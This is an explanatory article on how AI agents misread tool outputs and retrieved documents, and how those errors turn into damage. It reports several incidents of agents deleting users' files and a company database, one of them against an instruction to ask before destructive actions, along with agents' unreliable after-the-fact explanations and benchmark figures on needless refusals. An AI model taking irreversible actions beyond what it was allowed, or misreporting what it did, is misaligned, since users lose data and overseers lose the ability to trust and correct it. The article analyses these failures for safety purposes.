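# How perception errors turn into actions in AI agents that rely on tool outputs

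## What is a perception error in an agent that uses tools?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, works in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has finished its task. Agents edit software, search the web, manage files and fill in forms. A chatbot's mistake gives the user a wrong sentence, but an agent may click the wrong button, run unsafe code or submit the wrong form, as Jing, Hu and colleagues point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026).

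Perception errors are one source of mistaken actions. The agent acts on a false belief about the world, which arose from an error in how it obtained or interpreted information. The action may be sensible given that belief. For example, an agent told to remove empty folders makes no logical error when it removes a full one it mistook for empty.

### The loop, the tool call and the context window

A language model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness or scaffold, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with a final message for the user or with a tool call, which is a request that the harness carry out some operation,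 such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries out the operation, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

The model calls tools but never runs them itself. According to *How tool use works*, from the developer documentation of the AI company Anthropic, the model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never the code that produced the result. The result is the model's observation, and it can be text, data, a document or a screenshot. Error messages are observations too. When a tool crashes, Anthropic's software catches the error and passes it to the model as a tool result marked as an error.

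In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, then runs the tests again and gets three passes. It tells the user that everything works. That message depends on the output of a single command, and if the command had run the wrong tests, nothing else in the session would have shown the mistake.

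All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once. The window holds all the information the agent has about the task, apart from what the model learned in training. An agent can keep notes in a file, but it needs a tool call to read them back into the window. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost when this happens. Details of early observations may be lost too, because the agent then works from a summary of what the tool returned.

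### True state, observation, belief, action

Researchers often describe such an agent using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of how to make decisions without observing the world directly. In *PABU* (2026), the agent has no access to the true state, so it estimates the state from its observations and past actions and acts on that estimate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
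|---|---|---|
| s | the true state of the world | 480 of the 500 files in a folder have copies on a new server |
| o | the observation, exactly as the tool returns it | the text "480 of 500 copied" |
| ŝ | the believed state, on which the agent acts | the copy is incomplete |
| a | the action | wait, then check again |

With a subscript t for the step, one round of the loop is

sₜ → oₜ → ŝₜ → aₜ → sₜ₊₁.

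The last arrow doesn't show that the next state depends on the true state sₜ as well as on aₜ. The agent chooses aₜ based on its estimate ŝₜ, which may be wrong. For example, a command to delete a folder removes whatever is actually in the folder, even if the agent expected something else.

In the full theory a belief is a probability distribution b over all possible states. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) sets it out this way, with Bayes' rule for the updates:

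bₜ(s′) ∝ O(oₜ | s′, aₜ₋₁) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ₋₁) · bₜ₋₁(s).

The update starts from the old belief, predicts how the last action changed the world (T), and gives more weight to the states that would have made the new observation likely (O). Language-model agents do not usually keep an explicit distribution like this, so the single state ŝ is a simplification that stands for whatever the agent's written reasoning and actions take for granted. "Belief" here does not imply that the agent has an inner life. If an agent writes "the copy is complete" and then deletes the original, its ŝ is a state in which the copy is complete.

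An agent has a perception error when its estimate of the state, ŝ, contains something false about the actual state, s. The error matters when it is relevant to the agent's action. Missing information in ŝ is not by itself an error, since no agent knows everything.

Papers define the symbol o differently. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats the observation as part of the true state, so it can be incomplete but never false, and this definition can't describe a tool that returns a wrong answer. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) use o for the agent's internal representation of its input, so a broken camera and a misreading of a good picture both produce a bad o. Distinguishing a tool's errors from the agent's requires o to mean the tool's raw output, before the model processes it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning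 scientifically* (2026) draws the boundary between agent and environment in the same place and counts tools as part of the environment.

### Four ways to arrive at a wrong belief

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a folder of 500 files to a new server and delete the old folder once every file has a copy. The agent deletes the folder when only 480 files have copies, so 20 files are lost. In each of the cases below, the agent believed the copy was complete.

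A tool can return a false result. For example, a status tool might count the files it has queued instead of the files it has copied, and return "500 of 500". The agent reads this correctly. Engineers would call this a silent fault because the output is well-formed and gives no sign of an error. A "connection refused" message would be a loud fault. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists several silent variants, including plausible but incorrect data, a report of success when nothing has changed, and an old snapshot returned from a cache.

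In a **misreading**, the tool's output is correct but the agent misinterprets it. For example, the tool returns "500 found, 480 copied", and the agent takes 500 as the number of copies. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for agents that do legal research, classifies this error as "observation misuse". Its examples include a case date of 2018 read as 2008, and a model that reads only the first of five statutes returned by a search.

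**A misplaced result** is one the agent applies to the wrong call or the wrong time. Suppose the agent asked about two folders at once, and the "500 of 500" belonged to the other one. Codex attaches an identifier to each call and repeats it on the matching result, which links the two in the prompt, but a model can still mix them up later in its reasoning. Or suppose the folder held 480 files at noon, all with copies. By one o'clock a colleague had added twenty more, and the agent acted on the noon figure. *STT-Arena* (2026) calls acting on a state that has since changed "stale-state execution". This differs from the cached snapshot, which was already out of date when the tool returned it. A fresh query corrects the noon figure, but in the cached case it may return the same old snapshot.

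In a **fabrication**, the status tool never answered, or the agent never called it, but the agent writes that the check found a complete copy. *Agent-Diff* (2026) distinguishes claiming an action that appears nowhere in the record from asserting a state that does not exist, such as a file that nobody created. *AgentRobustBench* cites a bug report in which a model kept generating when it should have stopped to wait for the tool, and wrote the tool's response itself. It lists that bug under the same heading as tools that return incorrect data. The two look alike in a transcript, but repairing the tool won't stop a model from making up the tool's responses.

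The lost files look the same in all four cases, so the damage alone does not reveal the cause. An investigator has to check the log to see whether there was an observation, whether it was true, whether it concerned this folder at this time, and how the agent interpreted it.

### Bad plans and broken instructions

An agent can also do harm while seeing everything correctly. For example, it may know that twenty files have no copy but delete the folder anyway, because it reasons that the copying tool will fetch them later. Here ŝ matches s, but the plan is bad. If the copy is complete but the agent deletes the folder without asking, when the user had asked to confirm any deletion first, the agent is disobeying the user. If the agent misunderstood the request, it has a wrong goal rather than a wrong picture of the world.

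We can classify most cases by imagining that ŝ, the estimated state, had matched the true state while the agent's goal and reasoning stayed the same. If the agent would then not have taken the action, the perception error caused it.

Not all published lists of agent errors group them this way. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) counts invented intermediate results as planning errors, along with misunderstood goals and tools. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates guessing and fabrication from misread instructions and badly weighed constraints. Lin and colleagues list perception and memory separately, so they would not count an outdated memory as a perception error. The wider definition, which includes outdated memories, is more useful for explaining how a wrong belief turns into an action, because the folder is lost whether the false figure came from a tool or an old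 note.

Some cases involve both a planning error and a perception error. An agent that skips the status check because it treats it as unnecessary has planned badly, and the wrong belief it is left with is also a perception error.

### Perceive, plan, act

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In a textbook robot, sensors take measurements, software uses them to estimate the state of the world, a planner chooses a movement and motors carry it out. In *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020), a column in Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson explains that any controller, human or computer, needs a model of the thing it controls. When a controller's action causes an accident, she writes, the most common reason is that this model was wrong. For example, a pilot who doesn't realize the aircraft is in a stall won't try to get out of it. In the notation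 above, the controller chooses an action based on ŝ, its estimate of the state, but the action takes effect in s, the actual state.

Language-model agents run the same loop, which *ComplexMCP* (2026) calls observe, reason, act. Both kinds of system sense the world imperfectly, and both run in a closed loop, where each action changes the next input. Feedback that reaches the model can therefore correct an error. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the model can correct itself only through the feedback that the harness puts into its context. The two fields have begun to merge. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), language models direct robots, and the software between them logs the proposed action, the issued command and the observed outcome separately, because sending a command does not prove that the robot carried it out.

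The comparison weakens when it comes to measuring errors. A robot's estimate of its position can be off by ten centimetres, which is a smaller error than a metre. Control theorists use such distances to prove that a machine stays within safe limits if the error is small enough. A standard tool is the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much an output can change when the input changes a little. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines it as the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of inputs. For text, the denominator is hard to define. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that the distance between two images is straightforward to compute, but that it is not clear what to measure for two sentences. One could count changed characters, but "copied" and "not copied" are four characters apart and opposite in meaning.

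A small error in a command can also have a large effect, because deleting a file, unlike turning a steering wheel, is not a matter of degree. On many computers, the command `rm -r build/*` empties a folder named "build", while `rm -r build /*`, with one extra space, starts deleting everything on the machine that the agent has permission to delete.

Attempts to apply the mathematics to agents tend to avoid this problem. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models tool outputs as signals in a feedback loop and derives conditions for stability. It includes a term Δ for the ambiguity of natural-language messages, but sets it to zero and leaves it to future work. This is reasonable for a first theory, but it leaves out much of what a study of misreading would need.

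A software agent can usually recheck an observation more easily than a robot can. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that robots work under strict timing constraints. A file, by contrast, usually stays where it is while the agent checks again.

### A reliable part and a safe whole

A proof or measurement that an agent reads, say, 99.9% of tool results correctly is a component guarantee. It doesn't by itself establish system-level safety, which is a claim about outcomes, for example that the agent will destroy needed files less than once a year. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found the same gap in safety arguments for self-driving cars. They cite a template with one sample claim that an object detector finds the traffic light in 87% of images that contain one, and another that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, but no part of the template connects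 the two.

Salay and colleagues define a misperception as an output that differs from the correct output for the same input. Whether one is dangerous depends on the situation: failing to detect a car just ahead may be hazardous, while missing one far away may not matter. Their way of building the connection splits the probability of a crash into factors. For an agent, a simplified version would be

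P(harm from misreading) = P(D) · P(E | D) · P(harm | D and E),

where D is a situation in which a misreading would be dangerous and E is a misreading.

The component guarantee limits P(E), the average over all situations, but P(E) does not appear in the formula. If an agent reads 10,000 results with 99.9% accuracy, it misreads ten. Suppose ten of the results also come just before a deletion. The guarantee holds whether the errors all fall on harmless search results or all fall on the ten results that precede deletions, which could happen if, for instance, the deletion tool's output has an unusual layout.

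The other factors depend on things outside the reading component, such as which tools the agent has and whether anyone keeps a backup. Leveson gives the example of a gun that fires reliably, which is safe in an empty desert, though the same gun is unsafe in a crowded shopping mall. An agent's parts are also hard to keep separate. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that harnesses often add tool outputs to the model's context, where a single output can influence all the reasoning that follows. A figure that the agent misread at step 3 may do no harm until step 40, when the agent uses it to decide what to delete.

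## How does a misreading turn into damage?

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost a folder of files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Slashdot's summary of his post, he had asked it to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

### One failed command

WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's own analysis. Part of the agent's job was to rename the folder it was running in. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't do this from inside the folder and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder, `mkdir`, failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

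The agent then moved the files with the Windows command `move`, which puts a file into the destination folder if that folder exists and otherwise treats the destination as a new name for the file. Because the destination folder didn't exist, the first file became a file called "anuraag_xyz project". Each later file got the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last file remained.

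| Command | What the agent believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | The folder exists | The command failed and there is no folder |
| Move the first file | The file is in the folder | The file now bears the name meant for the folder |
| Move the second file | Both files are in the folder | The second file has replaced the first |
| Move the rest | All the files are in the folder | Only the last file is left |
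| Move everything back | The files are in the folder, ready to return | There is no folder to return them from |

Gupta looked for the new folder, couldn't find it and asked the agent to undo its work. The undo failed, and the agent told him, "I have lost your data."

If `mkdir` had worked, the same commands would have done what Gupta asked, so the loss came from the agent's false belief rather than its plan. The kind of perception error is less clear. The AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes an agent that misinterpreted a failed command, which suggests that it overlooked an error message. But the agent's explanation, quoted in a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, was that `mkdir` "likely failed silently". If so, the agent had no error message to misread, and the fault lay in the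 tool or the harness.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence because the model wrote it after the event and it conflicts with Gupta's analysis on at least one point. According to the explanation, the moves sent the files to an unknown location, but Gupta found that the files had overwritten one another. People in the Hacker News discussion disagreed about whether to ask an agent for its reasons. One argued that the model only role-plays how a human might answer. Another replied that the model can at least reread its context window, which some interfaces don't show to the user.

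One more command would probably have saved the files. Gupta points out that the agent never made a read-after-write check, which means reading back what was written to confirm that it is there. A listing after `mkdir` would have shown that the new folder didn't exist. Even a listing after the first move would have been early enough, because the file had only been renamed, not yet overwritten.

The whole account comes from one person's report. The database dates the accident to 21 July 2025, lists a single news article and uses hedges like "reportedly" and "allegedly". It also links to Gupta's bug report and to what he presents as the full session log, so other people can check his analysis. Few of the later accidents have this much documentation.

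### Deletions in 2026

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a live project, software for analysing historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent did ten jobs of this kind successfully.

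The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which the developer called the mirror. According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the developer's working files. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to.

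The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. According to the developer, the other 87% belonged to the live project.

On this account, the agent treated everything under the mirror's folder as part of the mirror, but 614 of the entries led out of it. The loss was final because the script also damaged the `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git stores a project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents to restore. The agent reported the problem with the words "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something", but by then the script had finished. It had been deleting more than 500 files a second, which left little time for anyone to step in.

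All of this comes from one developer's post on Reddit. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the post has since disappeared and says that the agent "allegedly" deleted the files. Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The cause is also in some doubt. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the agent mistook the junctions for actual folders, which would be a perception error. But the agent could also have identified the junctions correctly and still written a deletion script that followed them, which would be a coding error.

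A mix-up from August looks more like a false belief. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory, which normally holds all of a person's own files, for a temporary backup and wiped it. The agent replied, "Sorry, typo". The mistake may have been both a false belief and a typo, because the agent was trying to undo an earlier error when it deleted the wrong folder.

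A user of Cursor, another coding agent, describes a mixed case in a forum post titled *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*. The agent's visible reasoning included the line "the build folder may not have been fully cleared". Acting on that guess, it ran a series of recursive deletions, which remove a folder and everything inside it, and the user lost the whole drive. If the agent had looked and found the build folder empty, it would have had no reason to delete anything. But the guess alone doesn't explain the loss of a whole drive, so the commands must also have deleted far more than the agent's stated purpose required. This is again one person's account.

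In the best-known deletion of April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to erase the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) relies on the company's founder, Jer Crane, for its account. The deletion does not look like a perception error. When Crane asked the agent why it deleted the database, it wrote that it had decided on its own to delete a database volume to "fix" a credential mismatch, and that it should have asked first. It reportedly had instructions not to take destructive actions without explicit permission.

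So the agent believed that a deletion would fix the mismatch. The volume held customer records and bookings. The agent didn't say that it had mistaken the volume for something else, so on this evidence the case belongs with bad plans and broken instructions. But its statement may be no more reliable than Gemini's, and a false belief could still have led to the deletion. Crane said at first that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days after the accident, following a 30-hour outage.

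Something similar happened to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published in November 2026, reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. The agent blamed its "own carelessness", which could mean, for example, a misread file name, a reckless plan or a badly written command. The apology does not show what the agent believed about the files, so it would be wrong to count this as a misreading.

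An agent can also cause damage through a coding error, even if it has read its environment correctly. Notebookcheck describes an AI assistant that was supposed to delete temporary folders left behind by Python but wiped the user's entire drive because of a misplaced backslash in its script.

These stories are also a biased sample, because reporters rarely write about an agent that misreads a file count and then does nothing with it. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. To turn this count into a rate, one would need to know how many tasks agents carried out over the same period and how often they made the same mistakes without consequences.

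### Four stages between a wrong result and lasting harm

A more useful approach is to ask how often an error gets from one stage to the next. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, do this for tool results that reach an agent working on a different task, or that arrive after circumstances have changed. They distinguish four stages:

- **Result delivery:** the agent receives a result that is not valid for its present task.
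- **Wrong action generation:** after seeing the result, the agent produces an action that is wrong for the task.
- **Action acceptance:** the action passes the checks that could have rejected it.
- **Final-state error:** the action leaves the outside world in a lasting state that differs from the correct outcome.

For a misreading, the first stage becomes the agent's false belief, and the path after that is the same.

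An error can stop at any stage. The agent in the earlier example reads "500 found, 480 copied" and concludes that the copy is complete. If the user only wanted a progress report, the report is wrong but no files are lost. If the agent issues the command to delete the old folder, the harness may hold the command until a person approves it, depending on the user's settings. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code lets users require the agent to ask permission before certain actions, but that some programmers prefer to let it decide more for itself, partly to save time. If the deletion goes through, the files may still exist in a backup.

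That last possibility calls for a small change to the fourth stage as well. Zhi and colleagues count any lasting wrong state as an error, even if somebody could repair it later, so the PocketOS database and Baude's notes would both count. To estimate irreversible harm, the fourth stage has to include only losses that nobody can undo.

Let M stand for a misreading, W for a wrong action that results from it, A for the acceptance of that action and H for irreversible harm. The risk in a single step is then

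P(harm) = P(M) · P(W | M) · P(A | M, W) · P(H | M, W, A).

The vertical bar means "given that". The third factor, for instance, is the share of wrong actions accepted, counting only those that came from a misreading. The product is exact even if the four stages depend on each other, because each factor takes the earlier stages into account.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent misreads 5% of its tool results. It acts on 60% of those misreadings, the harness accepts 90% of the resulting actions, and 10% of the accepted actions do something irreversible. All four figures are illustrative, chosen to show the arithmetic, and they don't describe any particular agent. They give

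0.05 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0027,

or 0.27% per step. That is about one step in 370, which sounds tolerable until the agent works on a long task. If the steps are independent and each carries a risk p, the chance of getting through n of them without irreversible harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 200 steps, the chance of at least one such loss is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42.

Over 200 steps, the agent makes an average of ten misreadings, which lead to six wrong actions. The harness lets through 5.4 of these actions, and an average of 0.54 do irreversible damage.

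The next table changes one factor at a time.

| | Misread | Acted on | Accepted | Irreversible | Risk per step | Risk over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0.27% | 42% |
| Half as many misreadings | 2.5% | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0.135% | 24% |
| Fewer wrong actions accepted | 5% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.03% | 6% |
| Fewer irreversible actions | 5% | 60% | 90% | 1% | 0.027% | 5% |

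Cutting acceptance from 90% to 10% brings the total down to about 6%, even though the agent reads no better. To get the same result from better reading alone, the misreading rate would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.6%. Dividing any factor by nine has the same effect on the product, so the choice depends on which factor is easiest to lower in practice. Permissions, staging areas and undo functions all lower the last two factors.

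Lowering acceptance is harder than the table suggests, because the 10% applies only to wrong actions. A harness that rejected nine out of ten actions of every kind would be safe but useless, so the check has to tell wrong actions from right ones. Someone who approves commands by reading them may not be able to do that. In Gupta's session, such a person would have seen an agent moving files to a new folder, as Gupta had asked. A check on the state of the disk would have worked better. For example, a rule against overwriting existing files would have blocked the second move, before any file was lost.

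It is also easy to mistake shares of all trials for the conditional probabilities that the formula needs. Zhi and colleagues report each stage as a share of all their trials, which is a sensible way to show where errors stop, but multiplying those shares doesn't give the risk. In the example above, 3% of all steps produce a wrong action and 2.7% produce one that the harness accepts, so the conditional acceptance rate is 2.7 divided by 3, or 90%. Multiplying the four shares of all steps (5%, 3%, 2.7% and 0.27%) would give a risk of about one in nine million per step, when the true figure is one in 370.

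The last factor, the share of actions that are irreversible, can mislead as an average, just as reading accuracy can. If misreadings happen mostly during clean-up jobs, where more actions are irreversible, an average over everything the agent does will be too low.

The step from 0.27% to 42% assumes that steps are independent, and real steps are not. In Gupta's case, one false belief about one folder spoiled every move that followed. Such clustering can lower the chance of an accident. Suppose half of all tasks carry a risk of 0.54% per step and the other half carry none. The average is still 0.27%, but the chance that a 200-step task includes at least one irreversible loss falls from 42% to 33%, because the losses are concentrated in fewer tasks. But if one misreading makes later ones more likely, the average risk per step rises during the task, and a rate measured on isolated steps will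 be too low. Under any kind of dependence, the chance of at least one loss cannot exceed the sum of the risks of the single steps, here 200 × 0.27% = 54%, provided that the 0.27% is an average over whole tasks.

The formula also gives every irreversible loss the same weight, whether the agent deletes a draft or a project. A "step" can be very large, too. Gupta's agent lost the files through a series of moves, and a check between any two of them could have saved whatever was left. In the September accident, however, the agent put the whole clean-up into one script, so a harness that checked each command before running it would have had only one chance to stop 55,550 deletions.

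## What do agents get wrong when they read tool results and retrieved documents?

The risk calculation for irreversible losses assumed that an agent misreads 5% of its tool results. The real rate depends on what the agent has to do with the text. Picking one value out of a tidy list is easy for recent models, while finding every entry that meets some condition is much harder. The cases below all involve tools that returned correct text, because false results and screenshots cause different problems.

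### Reading a tool's output

Many tools return JSON, a text format in which named fields can contain further fields. A hotel-booking service, for example, may return dozens of rooms, each with a name, price, area and cancellation policy. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find information in such responses in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* They collected real responses from six services, covering hotels, hotel rooms, car rental, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings, with average lengths between 24,000 and 74,000 characters. They built 1,298 questions from 50 templates, each with a short program to compute the right answer. Of these questions, 580 ask for a single value, 394 ask for all the entries that meet a condition, and 324 require combining entries, for example by counting.

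The researchers compared two strategies. In direct reading, the model reads the response and writes the answer. In the other, the model writes a short Python program that extracts the answer, and software runs it. They also tried giving the model a schema, which lists the response's fields and their data types. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Model | Direct reading | Code | Code with schema |
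|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 62% | 74% |
| Llama 3 405B | 67% | 69% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 72% | 76% |
| Devstral Small | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| Mistral Large | 61% | 65% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56% | 32% | 41% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 52% | 33% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 70% | 76% |
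| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 67% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 31% | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 28% | 75% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 26% | 62% | 72% |

Exact matching overstates misreading because it also penalises a model that finds the right value but adds a sentence or a unit, which happens more often in direct reading. GPT-oss-120b may therefore have misread fewer than 72% of the responses. But accuracy stayed well below 90% even when another model judged the answers by their meaning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's agents probably do better.

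The type of question made a large difference, as the results without a schema show for two of the models.

| Question | Claude Sonnet 4, direct | Claude Sonnet 4, code | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one value | 95% | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| List all entries that meet a condition | 42% | 50% | 44% | 64% |
| Combine several entries | 60% | 72% | 46% | 74% |

To list all rooms under $112.89, a model has to compare every price with that figure, which a program does without mistakes. But a program can fail on details that a reader would notice immediately, such as a price stored as text beginning with "USD" instead of as a number. The programs written by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never crashed, so when they were wrong, they usually returned an ordinary-looking value with no error message. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which describes add-on components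 for agents, still recommends using code to process long responses, partly because this keeps the raw data from competing with the task for the model's attention.

To measure the effect of length, Kate and colleagues merged records into responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens (units of text averaging about four characters). GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. Models did better when the answer came near the end of the response.

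Length alone doesn't explain the errors. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts about drugs, enough to nearly fill its context window, and it looked up individual facts without error. Many of the facts were almost identical, but each was a short statement with a clear subject. Real tool outputs are messier. When Kate and colleagues cut the tool responses down to the parts needed for the answer, accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points. They could do this only because they already knew the answers, but the result suggests that clutter causes much of the difficulty.

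One of their examples concerns a trip from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki. The model was asked for the arrival airport of flight 1406, the first leg. The correct answer is Helsinki, but the model gave Stockholm, the arrival airport of the whole trip. It had copied the value from a field with the right name in the wrong part of the record.

### When the passage doesn't contain the answer

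Agents also read documents that a search tool retrieves, and these can be true and on topic without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about Ali's country, because Paris could be the one in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

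A careful model that lacks sufficient context should search again or decline to answer. Joren and colleagues found that providing passages made models less likely to decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no passages and 18.6% when it had some. Part of that drop is desirable, since many of the passages did contain the answer. But the models also often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Declining in all such cases would prevent these errors but also lose correct answers, because the best models got 35–62% of these questions right, from memory, by inference or by luck.

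Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured the problem more directly in *RefusalBench*. They altered questions that leading models could answer from a passage so that no reliable answer was possible, for instance by removing the name of a chief executive. With one passage, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused correctly 73.0% of the time. With several documents, the best was DeepSeek-R1, at 47.4%. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, so the models noticed more problems than these figures suggest. Some models refused too often. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-passage cases that called for refusal, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which covers somewhat newer models, the rate of needless refusals ranged from 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

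This is still difficult for newer models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Fable 5.1, on multiple-choice questions that allowed them to abstain. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. The rate varied much more between models, from 0% to 63% even when the correct answer was present. The test measures knowledge of Arctic science rather than reading, but it suggests that whether a model abstains depends more on its general tendency to abstain than on whether the correct answer is available.

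An agent can also mistake missing information for a negative answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that was asked how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing. Similarly, an agent might search for programs that use a file, find none in the passages it receives, and delete the file as unused.

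### When the model remembers something else

Facts that a model learned in training may also contradict the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) recounts older experiments that got different results on how often models follow the document in such cases. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in existing passages and found that models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written for the purpose, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the passages, because a swapped name may clash with the rest of the text.

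His own experiment used 450 questions, mostly about creative works (for example, who directed a film). He placed a sentence with a wrong answer before each question and counted how often the model repeated that answer.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees the sentence and the question | 99% | 98% |
| The model has already given its own answer | 85% | 84% |
| The same, for the best-known third of subjects | 72% | 71% |

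The prompt's instructions mattered even more. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, the models followed the sentence less than 8% of the time.

The sentences were false, so ignoring them was often the better choice. Ignoring a document becomes a misreading when the document is right and the model's memory is out of date. The second row often applies to agents, because their earlier conclusions stay in the context window while new results come in. A model is less likely to ignore a tool result about a user's own files, since it has no memory of those files. The risk is greater for things that have a usual value, such as a program's default settings, because the model may assume the default even when the document gives another value.

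### The right kind of value from the wrong place

As with flight 1406, an agent reading documents can take a value from the wrong company, year or version. Suppose a company extends its returns deadline from 30 to 60 days and keeps both versions of the policy on file. Search tools often rank passages by similarity of meaning, and *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a question about the deadline is about equally similar to both versions. The old version correctly records the old policy, and the agent errs when it takes that version for the current one.

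The same paper cites results from VersionRAG, a search system that tracks document versions. On a test about documents that change over time, it reached 90% accuracy, against 58% for ordinary search. Some of ordinary search's errors may have other causes, so the 32-point gap is a better indication of how much ignoring versions lowers accuracy than the 42% error rate. Zahn and Chana tested similarity search on groups of nearly identical facts about different things. The top result was the right one only 20% of the time, no better than picking at random from the group.

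In these cases the search tool may never show the agent the right passage. The agent can also go wrong when it has the right passage. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on company filings, has a category for answers where the correct evidence was in the context but the model relied on similar, misleading passages around it. Careful reading helps only if each passage includes its company and date, and search tools that cut documents into short pieces may separate a figure from the heading that gives this information.

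### What a shortened history leaves out

An agent may read a result correctly but lose it before it is needed. The simplest way this happens is truncation, in which the harness cuts off text that is too long. About 5% of the responses that Kate and colleagues collected would not fit into a context window of 128,000 tokens, and they left the longest ones out of their test. If a harness cuts a list of 500 files after the first 300, the agent sees accurate entries but may mistake them for the full list.

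Some harnesses also clear old tool results. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which the harness keeps the name and arguments of each old call but replaces its output with a short note. The agent can then see that it checked the copy, but not whether the check found 480 files or 500.

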